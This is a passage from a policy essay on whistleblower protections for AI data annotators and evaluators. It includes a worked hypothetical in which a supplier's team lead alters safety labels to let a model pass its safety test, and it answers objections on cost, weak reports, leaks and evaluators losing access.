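- **The AI Whistleblower Initiative** helps insiders at leading AI companies find specialised lawyers, often free of charge, and offers grants for their defence. Through its Third Opinion service, people can put a question anonymously to independent experts, without revealing confidential information. An annotator could ask, for example, whether a certain kind of relabelling would distort a safety test.
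- **Psst**, a nonprofit for people in technology and government, lets them store an account of a problem in an encrypted online safe. Its staff look for others who have described the same thing, so that nobody has to come forward alone. That helps a worker who has seen only a small part of a problem, but a match may never come, and storing an account isn't the same as reporting it.
- **The Signals Network** gives selected whistleblowers legal, psychological and practical support, including help in dealing with the media. It can do a lot for a person whose case is about to become public, but it can't take on everyone with a faulty batch of labels.
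- **Data workers' associations**, such as the Data Labelers Association in Kenya, know the local suppliers and can notice when several teams have the same complaint. They have little money, and a supplier may treat membership itself as a reason to stop giving someone work.

None of these groups can demand a supplier's records or make a developer reply. A developer could change that by naming one of the groups in its contracts and paying for the extra work, but workers would then have reason to doubt that group's independence. A safer arrangement would be for several developers to pay into a common fund, with workers' representatives on the board that spends it. Competitors can share such a system, as the garment brands have done.

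### A report about changed safety labels

Suppose an annotator in Nairobi works for a supplier to a Californian developer that also sells its model in the EU. Her team of nine has labelled 2,000 of the model's answers to questions about toxic chemicals. The model passes the developer's safety test if the team marks no more than 20 answers (1 per cent) as harmful.

**Supplier.** On 2 March 2027 the data worker reopens the batch and finds that 11 answers she marked as harmful now appear as harmless, still under her name. She notes the project code, the item numbers and the time, but copies none of the answers. The next day she reports the changes through the supplier's form and gets a receipt. The officer handling the report asks the team lead, who calls the changes routine corrections. The officer doesn't check the log and never replies to her.

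On 12 March the developer releases the model with a safety report that puts the share of harmful answers at 0.8 per cent. On 15 March the annotator's task queue is empty. The independent body has had the basic details since 3 March, and when the supplier's deadline passes on 17 March, it sends the next steps to her inbox.

**Developer.** On 18 March she writes to the developer, using the project code because she doesn't know the company's name. The developer uses its right to audit and finds that someone changed 96 labels from the team lead's account in 40 minutes. Restoring the original labels raises the share of harmful answers from 0.8 to 5.6 per cent. A second team relabels the batch without seeing the earlier results and finds 5.4 per cent.

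The developer also asks for the whole team's task records, so that it doesn't have to name her. The supplier can't explain why one person stopped receiving work, and has to restore her tasks and pay her for the days she lost. The developer tells her all this on 16 April, within its 30-day deadline. But it also says it won't correct its safety report, because a separate filter blocks dangerous answers after release.

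On 19 April she takes the case to the independent body, where a caseworker asks to see the evidence that the filter works. The developer refuses to share it. On 11 May the body gives its opinion that the published figure is wrong whether or not the filter works, and that nobody outside the developer can tell how dangerous the model is.

On 13 May the caseworker helps her send an anonymous report through the EU AI Office's tool. The office can demand the filter results, which the independent body could not do. She can send the same information to California's attorney general, because SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

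If neither authority has taken adequate action by 13 August, she could go public through a journalist. The contracts would stop the companies from enforcing her confidentiality agreement, but they wouldn't give her a legal right against dismissal under Kenyan law, so she would still need a lawyer's advice before doing so.

In this example, the developer released the model while the worker was waiting for the supplier, so 14 days is too long when a report concerns a safety test. Suppliers should have one working day to pass any claim of test tampering to the developer, without the worker's name, and the developer should hold the release until it has checked the log.

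### Objections

#### It would cost too much

Bommasani and colleagues accept that protecting contractors and other third parties could make companies more accountable. They warn that it also costs more, because developers may need extra reporting channels and legal frameworks. They don't estimate the extra cost.

If 300,000 outside workers used the system and one in 200 reported each year, there would be 1,500 reports. At ten hours each, handling them would take about nine full-time staff. Ten times as many reports would take about 94 staff, a workload the largest developers could share without much difficulty. These rates are guesses, and a case like the one in Nairobi would take far more than ten hours. The burden would be heavier for small subcontractors, so developers should pay for the shared channel and the notices.

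#### Weak reports would bury the serious ones

The German figures partly support this objection, since three-quarters of the complaints were irrelevant to the law. But BAFA received only about 19 complaints a month from its first in April 2023 to September 2025, and many people had no easy way to find out whether the law covered the company they were complaining about. A form that asks for the project code, the date and what the worker personally saw would filter out many irrelevant reports. Mass submissions are a greater danger, since two people sent the SEC a large share of its tips in one recent year. A receipt system can group repeated messages from one sender without ignoring them.

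#### People would leak secrets or make false claims

A report that lists item numbers instead of the items themselves reveals little if it leaks. The developer already has the items, and the independent body would need to see them only in disputed cases. The system should also record everyone who opens a report, so that an investigator could trace a leak.

A team lead could lose their job over a false accusation, so the developer should secure the log first and then hear the team lead's explanation before deciding anything. Some corrections to labels are legitimate, and the log may show that a second reviewer approved them. A worker should lose protection for knowingly lying but not for an honest mistake, or only people with complete proof would dare to report.

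#### Evaluators would lose access

Outside evaluators depend on the developer's permission, and losing it could end their work. Bommasani and colleagues cite research finding that companies discourage independent safety testing by implicitly threatening to ban researchers who expose flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbor like the legal protection for people who test computer security. A safe harbor would help someone who tests a public chatbot, but an evaluator of an unreleased model also needs the developer to keep granting access.

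A written access agreement could set a fixed period and let the developer end access early only for listed reasons, such as a security breach. If the evaluator had recently made a report, the independent body would review any decision to end access early, and the evaluator could finish its current test. Several evaluators could also report together through the body, which would make it harder for the developer to single one out.

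None of this requires a developer to invite the same evaluator to test its next model. A law could do so by letting a public authority choose the evaluators. Until such a law exists, an evaluation organisation that expects to report an unwelcome result needs enough funding from other sources to survive without that developer.
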